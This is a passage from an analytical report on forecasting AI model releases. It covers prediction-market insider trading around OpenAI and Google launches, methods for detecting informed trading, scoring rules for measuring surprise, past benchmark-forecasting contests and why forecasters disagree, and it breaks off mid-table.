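Past prices have also been well calibrated overall. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, sorted trades into ten price ranges. In every range, the average payout was within one cent of the average price. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, describes a Federal Reserve Board study that found Kalshi's central forecast on the day before every US interest-rate meeting since 2022 matched the actual decision. But sports, cryptocurrency and other price bets make up over 90% of the markets that Qin and Yang compare by category. Fewer than one in 250 concerns science or technology, so Polymarket's overall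 calibration is weak evidence that its bets on AI releases are well calibrated.

### How a release-date contract works

In a typical Polymarket contract, traders bet on whether OpenAI will release a new model by 31 March. A Yes share pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, and a No share pays the reverse. If one trader offers 30 cents for Yes and another offers 70 cents for No, Polymarket takes the combined dollar and creates one share of each. A Yes price of 30 cents therefore implies a probability of about 30%.

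Suppose an employee knows the launch is next week. Other traders are offering 10,000 Yes shares at 20 cents, 10,000 at 30 cents and 10,000 at 45 cents. The employee buys all of them for $9,500. If the model comes out on time, the shares pay $30,000, a profit of $20,500.

The purchase also changes the forecast others see. The latest price has gone from 20 to 45 cents, and the cheapest remaining offer might be 60. Other traders may copy the purchase, or they may think it was a mistake and sell, which lets the employee buy more. A rich gambler with no information would have moved the price just as far, so onlookers can't tell from the jump alone whether the buyer knows the date.

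The price of a Polymarket contract can also depend on its written rule for what counts as the event. Someone proposes the outcome, others can dispute it, and holders of a separate digital token vote on disputes. If the rule doesn't clearly cover a restricted release like Claude Mythos Preview's, the price partly reflects how traders expect the vote to go.

### Bets on OpenAI and Google launches

In early December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The Information reported suspicions that such traders had private information, perhaps because they worked at the companies they were betting on, but it did not identify the account owners.

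The sums were larger around the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT browser earlier that year. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales that Wired had reported. The owners of 13 wallets (accounts that hold digital currency) with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, about $24,000 per wallet. They had opened all 13 within 40 hours of the launch. An employee might open a new wallet for one bet to avoid being identified, but a regular trader has little reason to do so. One person can own several wallets, so the 13 may belong to far fewer people.

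Across all OpenAI events, Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Compound AI, another company that searches Polymarket's records, found at least one account that traded only on OpenAI events, according to Dubach. The account could belong to an employee or to an outsider who follows OpenAI leaks closely.

The best-known account linked to Google, AlphaRaccoon, made over $150,000 by correctly predicting the launch window of Gemini 3.0 in November 2025. It then made far more by betting on Google's annual list of popular searches. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to trade through the account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the engineer risked about $2.75 million between 15 October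 and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

These are allegations, and the announcement doesn't mention Gemini. The engineer's lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Even a conviction over the search data wouldn't necessarily show that the Gemini bets used inside information.

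The best evidence of an insider betting on an AI lab's secrets comes from OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that the company investigated an employee, concluded that they had exploited its confidential information on outside prediction markets, and fired them in early 2026. Gizmodo doesn't identify the employee or the bets, so the firing doesn't show who owned any of the flagged wallets.

A single winning bet is weak evidence of inside information. Suppose 1,000 new accounts each bet heavily on a launch. Fifty belong to insiders, who always win, and the other 950 win 30% of the time. The winners are 50 insiders and 285 outsiders, so only about 15% of them are insiders. Among accounts that win three such bets in a row, the share rises to about 66%. An insider who opens a new wallet for every bet never builds that record.

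### Searching the trades for insiders

Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow a wallet's bets without knowing who owns it. Three groups of researchers have used these records. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for suspicious bets. Roberto Gomez-Cram and co-authors looked for accounts that keep winning. Nechepurenko (2026) describes their study in detail in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score measures how far a price moved before the news was public.

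| Research | What it examines | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Ofir | One wallet's bets in one market | Over 93,000 markets, February 2024 to February 2026 | 210,718 suspicious wallet-market pairs, with about $143 million in unusual profit |
| Gomez-Cram and co-authors | An account's whole history | 1.72 million accounts, 2023 to 2025 | 3.14% of accounts classed as skilled |
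| Information Leakage Score | The price in one market | 12,708 markets, October 2020 to April 2026 | A usable score for 88 markets, 12 of them robust |

None of the main results is specific to AI releases. Mitts and Ofir cite the OpenAI browser launch as an example, but their sample covers the whole platform. Nechepurenko includes AI launches among the corporate events worth monitoring, but tests the score on a list of known cases that contains no AI release.

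Mitts and Ofir flagged a wallet's bets in a market by combining five signals: the bets were large for that market, large for that trader, profitable, placed close to the event and mostly on one side. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. The screen favoured profitable bets, which makes the high win rate less striking. The average unusual profit was only about $680 per wallet-market pair.

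"Informed" is also a broader category than "insider". Mitts explains in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that informed traders include people who built their own county-by-county models of the 2024 US election. Someone who tracked OpenAI's public software for signs of a launch could qualify too. But the screen left out positions below $500 and would miss insiders who kept their bets small, so Mitts and Ofir think the true total is probably higher than $143 million.

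Gomez-Cram and co-authors tested whether an account's profits could be luck. They kept the events it bet on and the size and time of each bet, but randomized which side it took, repeating this 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions. At that threshold, up to one in twenty accounts with no skill could pass by luck, so the 3.14% pass rate is weak evidence of skill by itself.

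Better evidence comes from testing the same accounts on other events. Of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events, 44% still did on another, compared with about 10% in similar studies of mutual fund managers. The skilled accounts' trades also predicted later prices and final outcomes. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram concludes that about 3% of accounts are responsible for most of the movement toward the right price. Other traders produce most of the volume but don't make prices more accurate, and their losses pay the informed minority.

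This supports the idea that accuracy comes from a few people rather than the crowd, but those few needn't be insiders. An account could qualify as skilled by betting well on basketball. The skill test requires bets on at least ten events, so it excludes an employee who bets once on a product launch and stops. A separate rule flagged 1,950 new accounts as suspected insiders because they bet on a single event and then stopped betting, but nobody has reported what fraction were insiders.

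However, Qin and Yang found that markets with more one-sided trading, which researchers often treat as a sign of informed traders, had larger forecasting errors. Hard-to-predict events may attract one-sided trading, so the result doesn't show that informed traders make prices worse. Qin and Yang had too little data to report their measure of one-sided trading for science and technology markets.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines the Information Leakage Score as:

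(price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 30 cents, reaches 65 cents just before the announcement and finally pays $1, its score is 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.5, meaning that half of the total price rise came before the announcement. Insiders may have caused that early rise, but so may good analysis or a rumour.

Release-date contracts are awkward for this method because their price normally falls as the deadline approaches without a release. Suppose a contract opens at 60 cents, drifts down to 30 and then pays out $1 when the model is released near the deadline. Its score is −0.30 ÷ 0.40 = −0.75, even if no one traded on false information. A later version of the method subtracts the expected decline.

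*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applied the method widely and found that it rarely works. Only 12 markets had scores that stayed similar when the assumed time of the news moved slightly. Of 32 markets linked to known or suspected insider trading, only one had a usable score. The others often lacked one because words such as "strike" left it unclear what had to happen. AI launches would have a similar problem, since press leaks and early access can make part of the news public before the official release.

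### Whether and when

The price of a "released by 30 June" contract combines the chance that the release happens at all with the chance that it happens in time. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) separated the two using sets of Polymarket contracts on the same question with different deadlines, which they call deadline ladders.

One week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents and the one for 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but they saw only a 27% chance that it would happen by the end of February if it happened at all that year (0.20 ÷ 0.75).

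Fan and colleagues scored 282 ladders on each day the ladders traded, for a total of 12,573 forecasts. Only about one-eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would happen. The gain on timing is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero.

They also examined 208 unscheduled events, such as strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic talks. One day before the first public report, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 50 cents or more for only 56% of the events with an open contract. For events with several deadlines, prices that day typically implied a date 18 days too late. In a comparison group of 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance, the prices were right every time.

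The study doesn't cover AI releases, which might be easier or harder to time. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks and meetings but 32 cents for military strikes. A product launch may be more like a meeting, since many people have to prepare for it, but that is a guess. One reason for pessimism is that OpenAI will almost certainly release another model eventually, so nearly all the uncertainty in a release-date contract is about timing, and the prices in Fan's data were weak on timing.

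A high price for a distant deadline can easily look like a warning that a launch is close. Suppose a contract with 30 days left costs 60 cents. If the release is equally likely on each remaining day, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance of a release in the next seven days is:

1 − 0.40^(7/30) ≈ 19%

When a market offers contracts with several deadlines, the same calculation can start from the nearest ones. Fan and colleagues tested this as a way to predict events within a week, counting a probability of 50% or more as a warning. Warnings based on the whole set of deadlines, called a ladder, were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for those based on a single contract. However, the ladders produced fewer warnings and missed most of the events.

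Traders' difficulty with timing doesn't show up in Polymarket's accuracy figures. Polymarket reported that 90.4% of its markets were on the correct side of 50% a month before they closed, but 74% of its Yes/No markets end in No. If a lab releases a model in December, every contract for an earlier month that was priced below 50% counts as correct, even if traders had no idea when the model would come out.

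Dubach mentions a bot that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by copying suspicious bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fan and colleagues looked systematically for an advantage in following apparent insiders. A few large accounts earned most of the profit from timing, but adding recent purchases by any group of accounts to current prices didn't improve predictions of whether an event would happen within days. Prices already reflected the information in the trades by the time outsiders could see them.

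### The dispute over insider trading

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop prediction markets, says of insiders, "you want them trading", because he thinks the purpose of a market is to inform decisions (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). If an employee's bet reveals a launch a week early, the public forecast improves, and competitors and customers can plan better.

Other traders pay for that information through their losses to insiders. Mitts and Ofir describe these losses as a transfer from ordinary traders, and consider it regressive in markets advertised as rewarding anyone with accurate beliefs. But betting against a better-informed stranger always risks a loss, so unfairness alone doesn't explain which advantages a market should forbid.

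The financial columnist Matt Levine, whose argument Dubach summarises, emphasises breach of confidence. Traders are supposed to look for information that others lack, but it is wrong for them to use, without permission, information that belongs to an employer, client or country. On this view, an analyst may bet on a launch date worked out from public code, but an OpenAI employee may not bet on one from an internal calendar.

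Insider trading could also make the forecasts worse in the long run. Suppose ordinary buyers of a 20-cent contract win 20% of the time, but one buyer in ten already knows that the event will happen. The average payout is 0.9 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.28, so anyone selling at 20 cents loses an average of 8 cents a share. Sellers have to charge more or leave, and the higher price is a bad deal for ordinary buyers, who may leave too. The economist Eric Zitzewitz argues that the lost trading would more than cancel any gain in accuracy.

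Gomez-Cram's results fit both sides, since a small minority of traders makes prices accurate and profits from the majority's losses. None of these studies shows how many insiders a market on AI releases can have before ordinary traders give up. Small markets are probably the most vulnerable, because a few informed bets can take most of the money available.

The platforms mostly oppose trading by insiders. Coplan once called it "a good thing" for people to have an edge in the market, but in March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting on outcomes the trader can influence. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) describes these rules and Kalshi's decision to block politicians and athletes from some markets in advance. The ban on traders who can influence the outcome matters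 for AI launches because a manager could otherwise profit by delaying a release past a deadline.

By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Kalshi bans insider trading, checks users' identities and monitors their trades. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) reports that Kalshi also asks traders in some sensitive markets to disclose their employment and has a whistleblower channel. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets.

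In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) applies an anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, to contracts on release dates. The rule is narrower than insider-trading law for shares because it generally requires deception or a breach of duty, so a person who overhears a launch date in a restaurant may be free to bet on it. Mitts and Ofir note that it was also unclear how far the CFTC's authority extended to Polymarket's offshore platform.

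Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. The first US criminal case is against a soldier accused of using classified information to bet on Maduro's capture. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that prosecutors urged a judge in August to let the case continue. A new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, as Tupikova (2026) explains in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

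If these measures work, release-date prices may reflect less inside information than they did in 2025. A forecaster who learned from the GPT-5.2 and browser bets to trust sudden price jumps could then give such jumps too much weight.

### How far ahead inside information reaches

The suspicious bets on AI releases came shortly before the releases. The browser wallets were less than 40 hours old at the launch, and the GPT-5.2 accounts placed their bets within about a week of the release. An insider has good reasons to wait, because an early bet ties up money for longer and the lab may change its plans. An employee who bet in September 2026 on an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have lost, and would have moved the price away from the correct outcome in the meantime.

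A price jump two days before a deadline may well reflect inside information, while the price of the same contract six months earlier probably reflects public trends and guesses. Early prices often don't exist. For 76 of Fan's 208 events, the main contract opened less than a week beforehand.

Release-date prices contain even less information about capability a year ahead. Few insiders know how good a model will be before the lab trains it, and a contract on the date gives them no reason to reveal what they do know about its capability. For example, the December 2025 contract would have paid the same if GPT-5.2 had been no better than its predecessor.

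## How to measure whether a release was a surprise

How much a release surprised someone depends on the probability they gave it beforehand, which depends on what they knew and how well they reasoned from it. Measuring surprise therefore requires specifying whose forecast is meant, when they made it and what information they had. For example, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 probably didn't surprise the Polymarket traders who had bet heavily on a release that week, but the people who sold them the shares had more reason to be surprised.

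*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) calls a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it makes the best possible use of that information. A bad miss may therefore come from poor reasoning, good reasoning with little information, or bad luck.

### Four measures

Surprisal applies to a single outcome. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

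surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome that the forecaster gave a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A 10% outcome has about 3.3 bits and a 1% outcome has about 6.6.

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, a simpler measure is the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to values up to and including the outcome x:

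percentile = 100 × F(x)

Surprisal is hard to interpret for forecasts of quantities because it is calculated from a probability density, which depends on the unit. Restating a release-date forecast in days instead of months adds about 4.9 bits to every forecaster's surprisal, so only differences between forecasters are meaningful.

The Brier score and the log score measure accuracy over many forecasts. For N forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

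Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

log score = (1/N) × Σ(surprisal of outcome i)

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The log score penalizes mistaken certainty more heavily. If a forecaster gives a release a 0% chance and it happens, their Brier score for that forecast is 1, the worst possible, but their log score is infinite, and later forecasts can't bring their average back down.

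Months ahead of trend compares a model with earlier models instead of with a stated forecast:

months ahead = (score − trend line on the release date) ÷ monthly slope of the trend

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above a trend that was rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was 1.0 ÷ (13.6 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.9 months ahead. This estimate depends on how the trend line is fitted. *Over eight months of progress in two* and its comments quote Anthropic's fits to its own scores before Mythos Preview, which have slopes from 13.6 to 15.7 points a year. A five-point lead equals 4.4 months at the lowest slope and 3.8 at the highest. Including the new model in the fit would pull the line towards it and make its lead look smaller. The estimate also needs an error range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, with a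 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

A model can be well ahead of trend without surprising a particular forecaster. Someone who expected progress to speed up might have predicted a five-month lead, and a model exactly on trend could surprise someone who expected a slowdown.

### Two forecasters and one chip system

Suppose a lab needs a new chip system to offer its next large model widely. The chance that suppliers finish the system on time is 0.4. If they do, the lab releases the model by a certain date with probability 0.7. If they don't, the lab may still manage on older machines, with probability 0.1. An outsider knows these probabilities but not whether the system is on schedule, and so combines the two cases:

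0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

A second forecaster has factory data that reveal whether the system will be ready. This forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 if it will be ready and 0.1 if it won't.

| Chip system | Model released by the date | Chance of this case | Outsider's surprisal (bits) | Surprisal with factory data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Yes | 0.28 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| On time | No | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.74 |
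| Late | Yes | 0.06 | 1.56 | 3.32 |
| Late | No | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

If the system is on time and the model comes out, the outsider is about three times as surprised as the forecaster with factory data. But in the second and third cases, which together have an 18% chance, the better-informed forecaster is more surprised, so the one who looks worse after a single release may be the one who knew more.

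The advantage of the factory data shows up on average. When a forecaster states the correct probability p, the expected Brier score is p × (1 − p), which gives:

Outsider: 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.224

With factory data: 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.3) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.138

The difference is about 0.086, although both forecasters reasoned correctly. A standard decomposition, which Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, sets out, explains where it comes from:

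Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is how unpredictable the event is to someone who knows only how often such events happen, here 0.224. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for stated probabilities that don't match how often the events occur. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so their penalty is zero. Resolution is how far the true chance of the event, given each forecast, varies around the overall average:

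0.4 × (0.7 − 0.34)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.34)² ≈ 0.086

The outsider always forecasts 0.34, so their resolution is zero. The difference of 0.086 therefore measures how much the factory data improve the forecast, and it isn't evidence that the outsider reasoned badly.

*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that adding information to an ideal forecast never worsens its expected score, and improves it unless the new information leaves the forecast unchanged. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part split to every strictly proper score, including the log score. In the chip example, the factory data lower the expected log score from 0.92 to 0.63 bits.

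Percentiles alone can't show an insider's information advantage. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly over the percentiles, however much the forecaster knows. An evaluator who checks only percentiles could therefore rate an insider and a careful outsider as equally good.

A forecaster who uses better information badly can also lose its benefit. Suppose the person with factory data is as optimistic about deadlines as Google's employees were, and gives a probability of 0.95 when the system is on time and 0.5 when it is late. The reliability term then adds 0.121 to the expected Brier score, raising it to 0.259, which is worse than the outsider's. Real forecasters' scores likewise depend on both their information and their judgement.

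### The 2021 contest and its successors

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on several benchmarks, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH, which has problems from school mathematics contests. The best scores at the time were about 44% and 7%, respectively.

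For June 2022, the forecasters expected 57% on MMLU. The result was 68%, which they had rated very unlikely. On MATH, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, according to a 2023 article in Planned Obsolescence that compares these forecasts with the results.

The MATH forecast missed by as much as it did partly because Google's Minerva model set the record on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. The forecasters would still have been wrong about how soon a large jump was coming, but the official score wouldn't have shown it.

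The prizes were only roughly $20 per participant for each question, so the contestants may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the main problem.

Forecasts for June 2023 were better. *AI forecasting two years in* reports the results of predictions Steinhardt registered a year ahead. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result, in what looks like a failure to use public information. Their median was at one point 72.5%, although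 Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

One participant in the Hypermind contest said in the comments that they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. The score, 86.4%, fell far outside Hypermind's forecast but would have had a surprisal of almost zero for that participant.

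A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, who were either subject experts or "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The table adds the surprisal in bits.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
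|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4) | 21.4% (2.2) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8) | 25% (2.0) |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% (2.3) | 43.5% (1.2) |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4) | 8.6% (3.5) |
| Total surprisal | 15.0 | 9.0 |

The six-bit difference is closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four, because the four questions weren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them. If the questions had been independent, the difference would mean that the experts had given this combination of results about 65 times as much probability.

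### Judging only the most striking releases

The experts' advantage also disappears when the AI questions are scored with the rest. Over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts on climate and on AI may have been different people, but checking only fields that progressed quickly is still risky, because it makes someone who expects fast progress everywhere look prescient.

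Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation. Each outcome had a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, one knew only the long-run average, and a third knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 standard deviations to the forecast. The table shows their mean squared errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
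|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows only the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Always exaggerates | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who always exaggerated was by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. In AI, someone who predicts a historic leap before every release will eventually be right, and news coverage will focus on that release. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, and recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. An evaluator would gather every release that a person gave a 70% chance of being a large jump, including the forgotten ones, and check whether about 70% of them were.

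### Forecasts nobody wrote down

That check requires written forecasts, which machine learning researchers rarely make. The evidence that a release surprised "the experts" is therefore often what they said afterwards. Planned Obsolescence cites Yoshua Bengio, who told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him and many others. Such statements are informative, but people who weren't surprised have less reason to say so in public.

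Memory is also unreliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more probable once it is known. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found this bias both when the same people judged an outcome before and after learning it and in comparisons between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Someone who gave a release a 10% chance but remembers saying 25% will report a surprisal of 2 bits instead of 3.3.

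People who are sincerely surprised by a release may still misremember what they forecast. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards what had happened, even though they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable than before.

Informal opinions may also be worse than the same people's considered forecasts. Steinhardt had concluded from hallway conversations that AI experts were underestimating progress even more than the contestants. But experts who gave formal forecasts in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt attributes this partly to effort and partly to selection, since experts who volunteer forecasts may be better forecasters. An evaluator should give little weight to a casual remark in either direction.

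### Delayed releases and saturated benchmarks

A late release can make a capable model look unimpressive. Suppose a lab finishes a model in April that is four months ahead of trend, but doesn't release it until October. By then the trend has advanced six months, so the same model appears to be two months behind. Someone who had wrongly predicted slow progress in capability would seem to be right, but only because of the delay.

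The completion date is the right one for judging a forecast of what labs can build, and the release date for judging a forecast of what customers can use. The choice matters more now that labs sometimes hold back a model because it is so capable, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. When the completion date is secret, outsiders can only estimate a range for how far ahead of or behind trend the model was when it was finished. Suppose the model in the example had appeared in October with no information about its history, and outsiders thought it had been finished one to eight months earlier. They should have placed it between one month behind trend and six months ahead at completion.

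The version of the model tested also matters. Epoch AI found that some people who thought GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity had used results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, not the stronger version that partners received in April.

A jump in capability may also fail to show up on a saturated benchmark, where the best models already score about as high as they can. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

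Suppose the best model scores 96% on a 100-question test, and a new model makes half as many errors, scoring 98%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.4 points, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. A forecaster who expected no improvement would seem to have been right, even if the new model was much better at harder work.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but that keeping the questions private made no clear difference. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, though that trend wasn't statistically significant. An older benchmark has more past scores to fit a trend line to, but it may be too saturated to measure how many months ahead of trend a new model is. Combining several benchmarks helps only if some of them are still hard. Epoch AI could measure the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos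 Preview properly only after other researchers had published harder cybersecurity tests.

### How many misses are evidence of poor judgement

A single miss is rarely enough to show that someone forecasts badly. Good forecasters should see outcomes they gave a 5% chance about once in every 20 such forecasts. Suppose that for poor forecasters these outcomes happen 20% of the time. If a person has made n forecasts of this kind and missed once, the evidence favours "poor" over "good" by a ratio of:

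4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)^(n − 1)

If the miss was the person's only forecast, the ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of "poor". If only a fifth of forecasters are poor to begin with, there is still an even chance that this one is good. With one miss in nine forecasts, the ratio is about 1, so the record isn't evidence either way. With one miss in 20, the ratio is more than 6 to 1 in favour of "good", because a poor forecaster would probably have missed several times. A single miss is therefore less damaging in a longer record, and an evaluator who wants to show poor judgement has to find repeated misses.

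A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges has a 1.3% chance of missing four or more out of ten, and a 4.3% chance of missing five or more out of 20, so records like those are good evidence of overconfidence if the questions are independent. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, two of the four results for June 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance. But both misses were about language models, so the contest was weaker evidence than it would have been if the questions were independent. Hypermind's second miss on MMLU, a year later, considerably strengthened the case for poor judgement.

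Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes even more data. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by an employee of Metaculus, simulated a perfect forecaster who knew the true probabilities and others who added random errors to them. In contests with 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with errors half as large won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

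In the chip example, an evaluator would need about 30 independent releases to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores, and about 60 to have an 80% chance. No lab releases that many flagship models in a few years, and combining several labs adds less evidence than the number of releases suggests. If one late chip system delays three companies' models, the three missed dates are roughly one piece of evidence about a forecaster's judgement.

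## Whether disagreement comes from information or interpretation

If forecasters disagree about the next AI model only because they have different data, publishing more about chips and test results should settle most disputes. If they would still disagree with the same data, finding the assumption on which they differ may be more useful.

### When disagreement should disappear

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, people cannot knowingly disagree. Suppose two people have the same prior probabilities, so they would believe the same thing if they had the same information. Each sees different evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

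The two people don't have to show each other their evidence. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), Cowen and Hanson explain that another person's opinion is already a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

Suppose a basket holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it has two heads. Each privately sees a different flip of the coin. The first sees heads and says 2/3, while the second sees tails and says 0. When the first forecaster hears the 0, they can work out that the other saw tails, and they move to 0 as well.

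AI forecasters sometimes update on a report without seeing all the evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates after METR's report on Anthropic, although Anthropic had redacted much of the key evidence.

More often, forecasters read each other's numbers and still disagree, which means at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. They may have different priors, reason badly, or doubt that the other person is honest or competent. The theorem doesn't show which condition failed. It also doesn't guarantee that people who agree are right, since two forecasters with the same mistaken prior can agree.

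### Having data and using it

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, developed a model in which all disagreement comes from information. Every forecaster has the same probability model of the world, and forecaster i reports:

pᵢ = P(event | Fᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the information the forecaster uses, which may be less than the information they have. For example, two people may hear the same campaign speech, one focusing on its content while the other watches the audience. In this model they have different information sets, although most people would say they interpreted the same speech differently.

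In this model, someone predicting AI releases who has read Epoch AI's chip data but extrapolates only METR's time horizons has the same information set as someone who never saw the chip data. The claim that all disagreement comes from information is therefore partly true by definition. To test whether publishing more data would reduce disagreement among forecasters, a researcher has to distinguish the data forecasters have seen from the data they use.

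The model is more useful for showing how to combine forecasts. In the coin example, suppose both forecasters say 2/3 after seeing heads. If they saw the same flip, the best combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The forecasters state the same probabilities in both cases, so combining their forecasts correctly requires knowing how much their evidence overlaps.

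Suppose two people each give a 2/3 chance that a lab will release a model this quarter. If both rely on the same SemiAnalysis article, their average is about right. If one has seen data-centre permits and the other has found the model's name in public code, the combined probability should probably be above 2/3. This is why averages of well-calibrated forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Some forecasting projects correct for this by extremizing, or moving the average towards 0% or 100%.

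### Bias, information and noise

The partial information model assumes that forecasters are calibrated, so it doesn't account for mistakes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) added bias and noise to the model in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

In their example game, forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The Brier scores in this table follow from that setup.

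| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
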